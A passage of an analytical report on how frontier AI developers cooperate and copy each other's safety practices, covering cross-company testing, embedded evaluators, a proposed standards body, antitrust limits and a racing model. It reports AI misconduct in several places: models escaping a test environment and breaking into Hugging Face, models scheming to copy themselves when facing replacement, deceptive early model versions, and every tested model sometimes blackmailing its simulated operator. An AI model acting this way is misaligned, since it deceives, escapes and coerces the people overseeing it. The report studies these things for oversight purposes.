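But staff don't always use that power to demand more safety. In November 2023, over 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated Sam Altman as chief executive. That board included some of the people at OpenAI most worried about AI's risks.

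### A letter signed across companies

In July 2026, employees of rival developers jointly asked the American government, in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". An early copy had 1,171 signatures, and the number soon passed 1,200. The signatories worked at companies including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Thinking Machines and Anthropic, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms to pace AI*.

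The signatories included senior leaders. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* names Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei; OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki; and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter.

Two companies responded favourably. Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI agreed developers might need to pace AI development and hoped to contribute to government-led work. Anthropic welcomed the agreement on the need for such tools, "including the ability to slow it". Meta declined to comment, and Google hadn't responded when Gold's article appeared. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic promised in these statements to slow down. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026),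 in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, counted both statements as endorsements of the letter, but stressed that its signatories had asked for preparation, not an immediate slowdown.

Schulman, who had by then worked at OpenAI, Anthropic and Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature that the letter helped establish "common knowledge". In game theory, this means everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. An engineer at OpenAI might favour coordination but assume that nobody at Google does, and an engineer at Google might assume the same about OpenAI. When both sign a public letter, each can see that the other is willing, which makes it easier to propose an agreement to their managers.

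The signatories agreed on less than one might assume from their number. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI said he didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they wouldn't become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but preferred a planned approach to a panicked one.

A week before the letter, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The news could have alarmed people at every company at once, so the letter doesn't prove that concern spread from one company's staff to another's.

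### What the Frontier Model Forum and outside evaluators pass on

The Frontier Model Forum is the main body through which large American developers share safety information. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It publishes technical reports and runs a fund for independent safety research.

In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had also agreed to share information privately. The agreement covers exploitable flaws in models, attempts to attack or misuse them, and capabilities that could cause severe harm. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, notes that very few details of how the sharing works are public. Outsiders can't count the warnings that members have sent or check whether anyone acted on them. If Google fixed a flaw because Microsoft had reported it, the fix would look like Google's own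 idea.

Evaluators that work with several developers provide a more visible link. In December 2024, Apollo Research published tests of whether models would scheme, meaning secretly pursue a goal their developers or users didn't intend. In one test, a model could find a note saying that a new version would soon replace it, along with a chance to copy itself elsewhere. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all schemed in at least one test. OpenAI included Apollo's results in its safety report on the model o1 that month.

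Anthropic then had Apollo test an early version of Claude Opus 4. Apollo found so much deception that it advised against releasing that version. Anthropic published the advice in May 2025 and described the changes it had made since. OpenAI and Anthropic had adopted closely related tests from the same outside organisation within six months. This is better evidence that an outside tester can carry practices between developers than similar wording in two policies would be, but it doesn't show that Anthropic was following OpenAI, because Apollo could have approached both.

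METR also tests how well models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others complete long tasks on their own. It helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, under terms that gave its staff unusually close access to OpenAI. An evaluator like this can't pass one developer's secrets to another, but its staff can use what they learn from each project to design a better test for the next. As a result, developers may end up with similar practices without speaking to each other.

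### What happened when Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models, and they published the results on 27 August. Each gave the other API access and relaxed some of the safeguards that would normally block dangerous requests, so that testers could see how the models themselves behaved. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

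OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions. On questions meant to provoke false answers, the Claude models refused to reply up to 70% of the time. The OpenAI models refused much less but made more false statements, so neither company's approach was clearly better.

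Anthropic put the models in simulated situations and watched for harmful behavior. It judged that o3 behaved at least as well overall as its own models. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, including requests about biological weapons and terrorist attacks. All the models except o3 showed some sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user. Every model sometimes tried to blackmail its simulated operator.

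Each company had developed its tests mainly on its own models and knew those models better, so the results can't support an exact ranking. The exercise was probably more useful for revealing blind spots. It gave Anthropic a reason to re-examine jailbreaks and OpenAI a reason to re-examine misuse, and each company saw a rival's methods in use.

It is less clear whether the results changed what either company did. OpenAI wrote that its newer model, GPT-5, had improved on sycophancy, false statements and resistance to misuse. But GPT-5 came out three weeks before the results did. OpenAI may have used Anthropic's findings before they were published, or it may already have been working on these well-known problems.

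Commercial rivalry also affected access. Weeks before the results appeared, *Wired* reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, which barred customers from using Claude to build competing products. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety tests. In September 2026, Elon Musk proposed that rival developers test each other's models before release, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). This would require much more trust than Anthropic and OpenAI's tests, which used models already on the market.

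### How far has the joint standards body got?

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have been discussing a more formal arrangement. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an American organisation that would test the most powerful models before release. He based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a broker-funded body that writes and enforces rules for brokers under a federal regulator's supervision. Hassabis wanted the new organisation to have industry funding, independent experts and government oversight.

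Hassabis's essay prompted the three companies' talks, according to CNN's sources in Scripps News' *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the talks were already under way when Amodei called for developers to coordinate on 12 September. At least on this point, Hassabis's essay therefore influenced the other two companies more directly than Amodei's could have.

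The strongest evidence that the project exists is OpenAI's statement that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, reported in CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. Hassabis has also promoted his proposal publicly. Most of the details come from unnamed sources. In late September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch the body, without government oversight, by the end of the year or early in 2027.

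The body's provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026), citing The Information, reports that the companies had approached two former White House officials, Sriram Krishnan and Arati Prabhakar, about leading it. It would turn the three companies' public safety commitments into practical benchmarks and help developers test models before release. As of late September, the companies hadn't decided whether it would test models itself.

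Without a regulator behind it, the body would lack an important part of what makes FINRA effective. FINRA can fine brokers or bar them from the industry. A voluntary AI body could perhaps expel a member, but that would matter only if customers or governments cared about membership. The lack of penalties was also a weakness of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme.

Shared membership doesn't guarantee agreement. Meta belongs to the Frontier Model Forum alongside the three companies, but its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, opposes industry-wide coordination on safety standards and reportedly advised President Trump against the proposal. If the proposed body launches, similar practices among its members will be weaker evidence of a peer effect, because the companies will have agreed on them in advance.

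### Confidentiality and the OpenAI dismissals

Cooperation between developers depends on employees who talk to outsiders, but those conversations can also leak secrets. California law lets staff join a rival but still protects trade secrets, so a safety researcher can take skills to a new job, though not confidential test results. Some companies have restricted departing staff more than the law does. OpenAI used to have departing employees sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It released most of them from these agreements in May 2024, after *Vox* reported on the practice.

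On 1 October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired the safety researchers Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Its investigation found that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026). The researchers responded a week later with a public letter to OpenAI's safety committees and board.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes his posts, in which he wrote that OpenAI told him verbally it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong. He believes OpenAI really fired him for repeatedly warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety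 organisations, and he denied leaking intellectual property. Wang feared other employees would conclude that they could lose their jobs for raising concerns or working closely with outsiders.

OpenAI's research leaders rejected this account on 9 October, in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. They wrote that the investigation had found a breach beyond what the letter described, that the decision had nothing to do with safety concerns, and that OpenAI had never fired anyone for raising them. They also said the company was finalising contracts with outside assessors and remained committed to embedding them.

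Neither side has published enough to settle the dispute. OpenAI didn't say what information the researchers allegedly mishandled, and the researchers can describe only what they know and what OpenAI told them. They may have broken a rule, and OpenAI may also have enforced it more strictly because their work was inconvenient. The close timing is weak evidence of retaliation, because people who work with outside investigators have more chances both to annoy their managers and to mishandle information.

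The dismissals could affect cooperation whichever account is right. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that, according to the letter, Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable and had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. If employees can't tell which conversations OpenAI will punish, the cautious ones may also avoid conversations OpenAI wants them to have. Clear written rules about what staff may tell evaluators would reduce that risk without requiring OpenAI to tolerate leaks.

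OpenAI and the researchers agree that one company can't solve the monitoring problem alone, and OpenAI's statement called for an industry-wide commitment. A developer might be able to build a faster or cheaper model by letting it reason in a form that people can't read. A company that kept its model's reasoning readable could then lose customers to one that didn't, so each has reason to want a promise from the others first.

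### Should antitrust law make room for cooperation?

American antitrust law prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Felstead argues that even a small chance of prosecution or a lawsuit may deter developers from useful cooperation. In December 2024, the two federal antitrust agencies withdrew their joint guidelines on how competitors could collaborate lawfully. Anthropic had asked for guidance on AI safety earlier that year.

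The legal risk depends on what developers want to do together. Felstead describes several forms of cooperation, some much closer to an ordinary cartel than others.

| Form of cooperation | Nearest example | Most obvious antitrust concern |
|---|---|---|
| Testing each other's models | Anthropic and OpenAI, 2025 | Sharing commercially sensitive information |
| Reporting flaws and incidents | Frontier Model Forum agreement, 2025 | Sharing commercially sensitive information |
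| Setting common standards | Planned standards body | Shutting out smaller rivals |
| Pausing together when a model proves dangerous | Proposal by Alaga and Schuett, 2023 | Agreeing to limit output |

Developers have already done the first two without a special exemption, so antitrust law hasn't prevented the milder forms of cooperation, though fear of it may have limited what they shared. A joint pause is much harder to defend under existing law, because competitors would be agreeing to hold back products. Safety may require such an agreement if no company would pause unless the others did.

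Felstead suggests that Congress could build on existing laws for shared research and information. One such law, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, lets companies notify the government of a joint project. If a court later finds that the project broke antitrust law, the companies generally owe only actual damages instead of three times that amount. In September 2026, Amodei asked for a narrow waiver so that developers could coordinate on safety standards.

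Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that sought exemptions while lobbying for new rules. He warned that outsiders could see this as "moat digging", or building barriers to keep competitors out. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of Cohere, a much smaller developer, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Gomez has a commercial interest in resisting their rules, but his concern about who writes them is reasonable.

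Smaller companies worry about common standards because the same compliance cost takes up a larger share of their revenue. If a standard required tests that cost $50 million a year, a developer with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, while one with $500 million would spend 10%. The large developer might welcome such a standard even if the tests did little for safety. Applying the expensive requirements only to the most capable models would help, as would giving smaller companies a say in the rules.

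Cooperation can also hold standards down. In 2021 the European Commission found that Daimler, BMW and Volkswagen had used technical meetings to agree not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. They had the technology to do better. The Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million in total, while Daimler avoided a fine by revealing the cartel. AI developers could make the same kind of bargain, for example by agreeing to test only for the risks listed in a common standard.

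An exemption would therefore be safer if it covered minimum standards and left every developer free to exceed them. Exchanging warnings about dangerous flaws also seems easy to protect, since it gives members little opportunity to fix prices or exclude rivals. A joint pause needs more supervision, because companies could otherwise use it to protect their profits. Outsiders would have to confirm that a danger had triggered the pause and decide when it should end.

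## When one AI developer raises its standard, do rivals match it?

A developer can raise a standard without an agreement with its rivals and hope they follow, which poses no antitrust problem. The best-documented recent case concerns embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access to its internal systems, records or staff. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic promised to bring them in, and OpenAI promised the same thing that day. Two months later, OpenAI had signed agreements with four organisations, but on weaker terms than Anthropic had given its main evaluator. This sequence of events can't yield a causal estimate, but the companies and evaluators have published enough detail to test some explanations.

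### The pledge and the replies

Outside testing was already common before the pledge. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), published ten months earlier, describes how independent experts checked the company's claims about dangerous capabilities and safeguards. Embedded evaluators can also watch a model in training, see how the company decides whether to release it, and question staff. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), this access lets them check whether a company keeps its safety commitments.

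Dario Amodei made Anthropic's pledge to embed evaluators in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called on AI companies to slow the growth of their models' capabilities. Embedding evaluators was the first step in his plan, and Anthropic could take it alone. Sam Altman replied that OpenAI would embed evaluators too, and promised them "employee-like access". Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also backed the essay, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned that a handful of organisations shouldn't control oversight, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Nvidia's Jensen Huang was less enthusiastic about the essay, saying that each company was responsible for its own products and shouldn't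 release one it wasn't confident in.

On 18 September, more than a hundred researchers and heads of organisations responded with an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They cited posts by Amodei, Altman, Musk, Nadella and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis as calls for embedded evaluation, and set five conditions for making it credible. Evaluators should be independent of the company and control what they write. Each company should bring in several organisations with different expertise. The methods, findings and terms of access should be public, with only narrow redactions. Companies shouldn't retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings. Evaluators should be able to see what the company's highly privileged employees can see, and to speak to staff one to one.

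On 29 September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the accord as a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The Associated Press reported that it is voluntary and also covers internal controls and a board committee. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #188*, it also gave the companies permission to meet and agree on safety standards.

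Anthropic announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work inside the company. OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering four organisations. Two of them, METR and Apollo Research, had tested OpenAI's models before. The others were Transluce, a non-profit laboratory that studies how models behave, and Goodfire, a company that makes tools for examining the internal workings of models.

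Apollo will examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company, and whether its safeguards would detect this. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. Transluce will assess OpenAI's own tests of its models' behaviour. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers fix problems.

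### What the evaluators can see and publish

The fullest accounts of METR's position at Anthropic are NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, and Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. For OpenAI, the most detailed terms are Transluce's and Apollo's. Transluce describes its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* and Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* report Apollo's.

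| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo and Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Under way by 15 October 2026 | Apollo: four months. Transluce: six weeks from early December |
| Systems | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams can use, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Selected models, data and test results, agreed for each assessment |
| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information with METR as they would with a colleague | Apollo: staff whom OpenAI authorises, though Apollo can suggest others |
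| Internal messages | Presumably part of the access that risk teams have | No access to Slack, according to critics |
| Publication | No veto. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly dispute | OpenAI can request redactions. Transluce can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Payment and conflicts | METR takes no money from AI companies but uses their models free of charge | Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs |

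The restrictions on staff contact could matter a great deal. If an OpenAI engineer who isn't on the approved list comes to Apollo with a worry, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, whereas an Anthropic engineer could simply tell METR. Even after involving OpenAI, Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

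METR can also publish its views on Anthropic's models, incidents and practices. The four assessments at OpenAI are narrower, and Mowshowitz points out that none of them checks whether the company follows its own safety rules. Checking this is one of the main reasons to put an evaluator inside a company, because an outsider can test whether a released model resists misuse but can't easily find out whether staff skipped a test the company had promised to run.

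Transluce is also limited in what it can publish. It will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, and outsiders may know least about such models. Its complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The assessment could still change what OpenAI does if the committee takes the findings seriously, but the public won't be able to tell whether it has.

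OpenAI's programme is better than Anthropic's in some respects. It began with four organisations working on different problems, which is closer to what the open letter asked for. When Anthropic announced its three tiers of access, METR was the only evaluator in the highest. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in the lowest tier, needs Anthropic's permission to publish. Transluce has more freedom at OpenAI, where it controls the text of its report, subject to the limits above, and will disclose which access requests OpenAI approved and declined.

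METR's access has practical limits too. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that six people can't audit a company of Anthropic's size. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. The three people who investigated July's break-in at Hugging Face had a similar problem. They spent six days at OpenAI in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material to read that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly less reliable than human researchers.

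### Who the evaluators work for

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture, not METR. The companies announced their partnership on 18 September, the same day as the open letter, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years. Faculty, an AI business that Accenture owns, leads the work.

The letter's signatories wrote that evaluators shouldn't have "other significant commercial business" with the developers they assess. Accenture appears to fail that condition. In December 2025 it formed a joint business group with Anthropic to sell Claude to large organisations, and planned to train about 30,000 of its staff to use the model. A damning report on Claude's safety could hurt Accenture's sales. Even if Faculty's evaluators are honest, outsiders would have reason to doubt a favourable report.

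Anthropic also pays Accenture directly. The letter doesn't rule that out, since it prohibits only payment that depends on the findings. Anthropic said that the urgency of the work justified the arrangement and that the money should eventually come from pooled or government funds. The two companies would spend $2 billion over five years, an average of $400 million a year. METR reported in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, a large sum for a non-profit evaluator. Accenture, which has the most obvious conflict of interest, therefore has access to far more money than METR.

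Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. Goodfire's relationship with OpenAI raises a similar question. The Information has reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's assessment looks a lot like contract work, since its main readers will be OpenAI's own researchers.

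Both developers choose who assesses them. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. Unlike a bank, an AI developer can pick its evaluators and decide which records to show them. It could also end the arrangement if it disliked the results, although that would look bad.

### Is OpenAI's access "employee-like"?

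Several safety researchers say OpenAI hasn't given evaluators what Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's Slack messages. An employee who could speak only to approved colleagues and had no Slack would struggle to work. Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI had recently dismissed, calls Altman's words an "awkward overpromise" that the company is now quietly abandoning.

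Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, also objects that OpenAI calls the assessments "collaborations" and sets different terms for each assessor.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors could ask to speak to employees who weren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the programme, wrote that OpenAI was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

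The critics are right about OpenAI's present terms. There is a lack of standards, as Anthropic acknowledged in September. That explains why OpenAI might start cautiously, but not why it promised employee-like access and then withheld things that ordinary employees have. By November, OpenAI could also draw on the conditions in the evaluators' letter and Anthropic's arrangement with METR. Transluce, which had agreed to OpenAI's terms and had no obvious reason to belittle them, wrote that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's.

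OpenAI has some reason to be careful. Attackers stole a key to public AI models from METR earlier in 2026 and later probed its systems, though METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. An evaluator who works for several developers could also accidentally leak one company's secrets to another. Anthropic shares this concern, which is partly why it withholds model architecture from METR. The METR team embedded at Anthropic can't share its work even with METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. But Anthropic still lets evaluators talk freely to its staff.

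The gap could close in early 2027, when OpenAI and Transluce intend to carry out a second assessment, lasting about eight weeks, with broader access and information on how test results affect decisions to release a model. OpenAI has also tentatively agreed to a further assessment by METR of how well OpenAI monitors its models. If evaluators in 2027 can read internal messages and approach any employee, OpenAI will have matched Anthropic, though late. If the second round has the same limits as the first, caution about a new practice will be a less convincing explanation for them.

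### Google, Meta, xAI and Microsoft

By December 2026, Google, Meta and xAI had signed the White House accord, but UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* does not list Microsoft among the signatories. Hassabis, Musk and Nadella had spoken in favour of embedded evaluators. Zuckerberg opposed industry-wide coordination, so the accord adds most in Meta's case.

None of this shows that outside evaluators have unrestricted access to these companies' systems. Signing the accord is a promise that, as Anthropic describes it, a company could keep by hiring a conventional outside auditor. Endorsing Amodei's idea commits a company to even less. In the terms used for frontier safety policies, both are announcements, while the agreements with METR, Apollo and Transluce are written rules that will soon produce observable conduct.

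It is also too early to call the four companies holdouts. OpenAI signed its agreements just over nine weeks after its promise, and evaluators and developers can negotiate for a long time before either announces anything. Google was discussing a joint standards body with Anthropic and OpenAI during the same months, and its managers may have thought that a better use of their time than copying Anthropic's arrangement. The statements by Hassabis, Musk and Nadella suggest that none of them wanted to be seen opposing the idea in the week after the essay.

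### Example, incidents or politics?

OpenAI might have brought in evaluators even without Anthropic's example. The break-in at Hugging Face and the disclosures of similar incidents that followed gave every developer a reason to want outside scrutiny, or at least to be seen accepting it.

OpenAI had already begun to respond before Amodei wrote his essay. On 28 July, METR published a proposal for how outsiders could investigate such incidents and what access they would need. By late August, two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit had worked on site at OpenAI and published their findings. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that staff time going into safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, and that it grew significantly faster after the company responded to the July incident. So OpenAI would likely have given outside evaluators some further role even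 without the essay.

The incidents don't explain the timing or wording of Altman's promise very well. If they alone had prompted it, and it was equally likely to come on any of the hundred days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, it would have had a 1% chance of coming on the same day as Amodei's essay. Some other news that week could have prompted both men, but Altman was openly replying to Amodei and promised to do the same thing. Few cases of one AI developer responding to another are as clear. Anthropic's idea of a "race to the top" predicts this kind of response, at least in public promises.

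The White House accord can't have prompted the promise, because it came 17 days later, but it may still have helped turn the promise into contracts. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI wrote that its assessments also supported its commitments under the accord. This doesn't amount to an admission that political pressure forced the company to act, although the article took it as one. Companies like to mention commitments they have kept, and Anthropic cited the accord in October even though it had announced its own plans before the signing.

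OpenAI also seems to have been negotiating with outside assessors by the time of the accord. Mikita Balesni, another of the dismissed researchers, recalled seeing them bargain with the company over small improvements in access during the week he left. OpenAI confirmed the dismissals on 1 October, two days after the signing. If Balesni is right, the accord probably didn't start the talks, though it may have made it more embarrassing for OpenAI to let them fail. California sued OpenAI over its safety record in the week the company announced the agreements, but Transluce's announcement is dated 13 November, so the suit seems to have come too late to be the cause.

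The accord could even have weakened the pressure to match Anthropic. Before 29 September, people could judge OpenAI only by Altman's promise of employee-like access. Afterwards, OpenAI could point to the accord, which many kinds of outside assessment would satisfy. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI's November announcement mentioned the accord but not Altman's promise, and worried that the company was retreating to the easier commitment. The omission proves little by itself, but it is consistent with OpenAI falling back on the accord's narrower terms.

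The evidence for a peer effect is therefore strong for the promise and much weaker for the contracts. OpenAI had a month to study METR's terms at Anthropic before announcing its own, and still offered less, so it probably didn't expect to lose many customers or staff over the difference. Customers who use a chatbot or a coding tool have little reason to ask whether an evaluator can read the developer's Slack messages.

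The evaluators may have had more influence on the terms. Reuters reported in October that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, and that Anthropic had recently become more open in its negotiations. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and be open about redactions. METR works with both developers, so it could have used the better offer from one as an argument with the other, but there is no public record that it did.

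OpenAI probably also moved quickly in part because embedding evaluators was, of the steps Amodei proposed, the least likely to slow a developer down. AI companies have presented it as a way to make progress safer without delaying it. Competitors of listed companies also copied good deeds more readily than they reduced harm. OpenAI's quick promise to admit six researchers is therefore weak evidence that it would match a rival's more demanding safeguards.

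### Biological safeguards in 2025

An earlier pair of decisions looks like matching, but each company's assessment of its own model is a simpler explanation. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, including filters to block help with biological weapons and better protection against theft of the model. Its testers had found that the model might be able to help a novice make such a weapon. Eight weeks later, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could carry out tasks on a computer by itself. OpenAI treated it as its first product with "high" biological capability under its safety policy and added similar safeguards.

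Both companies' written policies called for more safeguards once a model reached a certain level of ability, and their models were improving at similar rates. If Anthropic's models reached that level in May and OpenAI's in July, the safeguards would appear two months apart even if neither company knew what the other was doing. In February 2025, three months before Anthropic acted, OpenAI had also warned in the safety report for its deep research tool that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats, so it already expected to cross its own threshold.

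Anthropic's example might have had a smaller influence. Each company added its safeguards as a precaution, without conclusive evidence that its model could give a novice meaningful help. OpenAI's managers may have found it easier to do this after seeing Anthropic do it and still sell its model. But they had their own tests and a rule to follow, so the example was probably not decisive. Embedded evaluators are different because neither company had a rule requiring it to admit them once its models reached a certain level.

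Anthropic didn't raise its standard in every respect that May. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had promised in 2023 to define its next, stricter level of safeguards before it needed the current one, but hadn't fully done so when it released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic replied that a revision in October 2024 had replaced the promise. A rival that wanted to match Anthropic could have copied the new safeguards, the looser timetable or both.

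### OpenAI's own first moves

OpenAI has also tried to set standards. Four days after Amodei's essay, it released the first six of what it said would be regular reports on unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models, according to CNA's *Anthropic, Accenture to invest $2 billion in AI model evaluation*. This went beyond what Anthropic had asked of its rivals. Having just promised to match a competitor, OpenAI may also have wanted to show that it could lead. If so, one developer's example can prompt a different safety practice at another. The reports could equally be a response to the July incident, since OpenAI had the most to explain.

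On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made a more ambitious proposal. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), he wants developers to compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and then agree on limits that none would cross until they had better ways to understand and monitor AI behaviour. OpenAI published its own measurements as a first step. Pachocki acknowledged that this would give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood.

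The usual formula is:

$$\text{log-perplexity} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

Here $N$ is the number of pieces of text in the test, and $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next. Lower scores mean better predictions. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, which is equivalent to giving the right answer a typical probability of 37%. GPT-4 scored about 0.91 (40%). A later model reached about 0.76 (47%) and, at that level, began to solve open mathematics problems that OpenAI had been setting its models. OpenAI expects further major capabilities to appear between about 0.70 and 0.68 (around 50%).

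Rivals would find this limit hard to copy exactly. OpenAI's figures come from test material in its internal code, so Anthropic or Google can't calculate comparable ones without a shared set of texts. If developers shared one, somebody would have to make sure nobody trained on it. Pachocki also acknowledged that a model can become more capable by reasoning for longer, with no change in perplexity. A developer could therefore stay within the limit and still build a more dangerous system.

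Neither Pachocki's post nor TechCrunch's report mentioned another developer that had agreed to the idea. If one does follow, the copying should be easy to recognise, because developers are much less likely to come up with a perplexity limit on their own than the general idea of outside evaluation. Publishing a score would be a fairly easy way to respond. A developer would give up far more by holding back a model because it had reached the limit, especially if a rival kept going.

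## When a rival moves faster or lowers its safeguards, do others follow?

A developer that pauses training or holds back a finished model gives its competitors time to overtake it. Anthropic cited this problem in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause if it couldn't make its models safe enough. Researchers have built formal models of how such pressure could work. The evidence on what AI developers have done consists of written rules, statements by staff and sequences of events. It includes no estimate of how much a rival's actions caused other developers to follow.

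### A race to build the first powerful AI

The best-known model comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, a technical report that a journal published in 2016. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability and chooses how much care to take, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Care slows a team down:

$$\text{score} = \text{capability} - \text{care}$$

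The team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with a probability equal to that team's level of care, and otherwise causes a disaster that is equally bad for everyone. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 minus its enmity towards that rival. A team with an enmity of 0 therefore values a rival's success as much as its own, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers it no better than a disaster.

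Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, A is ahead by 0.4, and enmity is 0.5. If A chooses a care level of 0.8, B can overtake it only by cutting its own care to just below 0.4, so winning would be worth slightly less than 0.4 to B. Letting A win is worth 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4, so B leaves A alone. But if A chose 0.9, B could win with a care level of almost 0.5, which is better than the 0.45 it would get by losing. B would cut corners and A would have to respond. The most care A can take without provoking B is therefore:

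$$\text{leader's care} = \frac{\text{lead}}{\text{enmity}}$$

up to the maximum of 1. If A's lead shrinks to 0.1, its care falls to 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises from 20% to 80%. B doesn't need to release a reckless product for this to happen. It only needs to be close behind.

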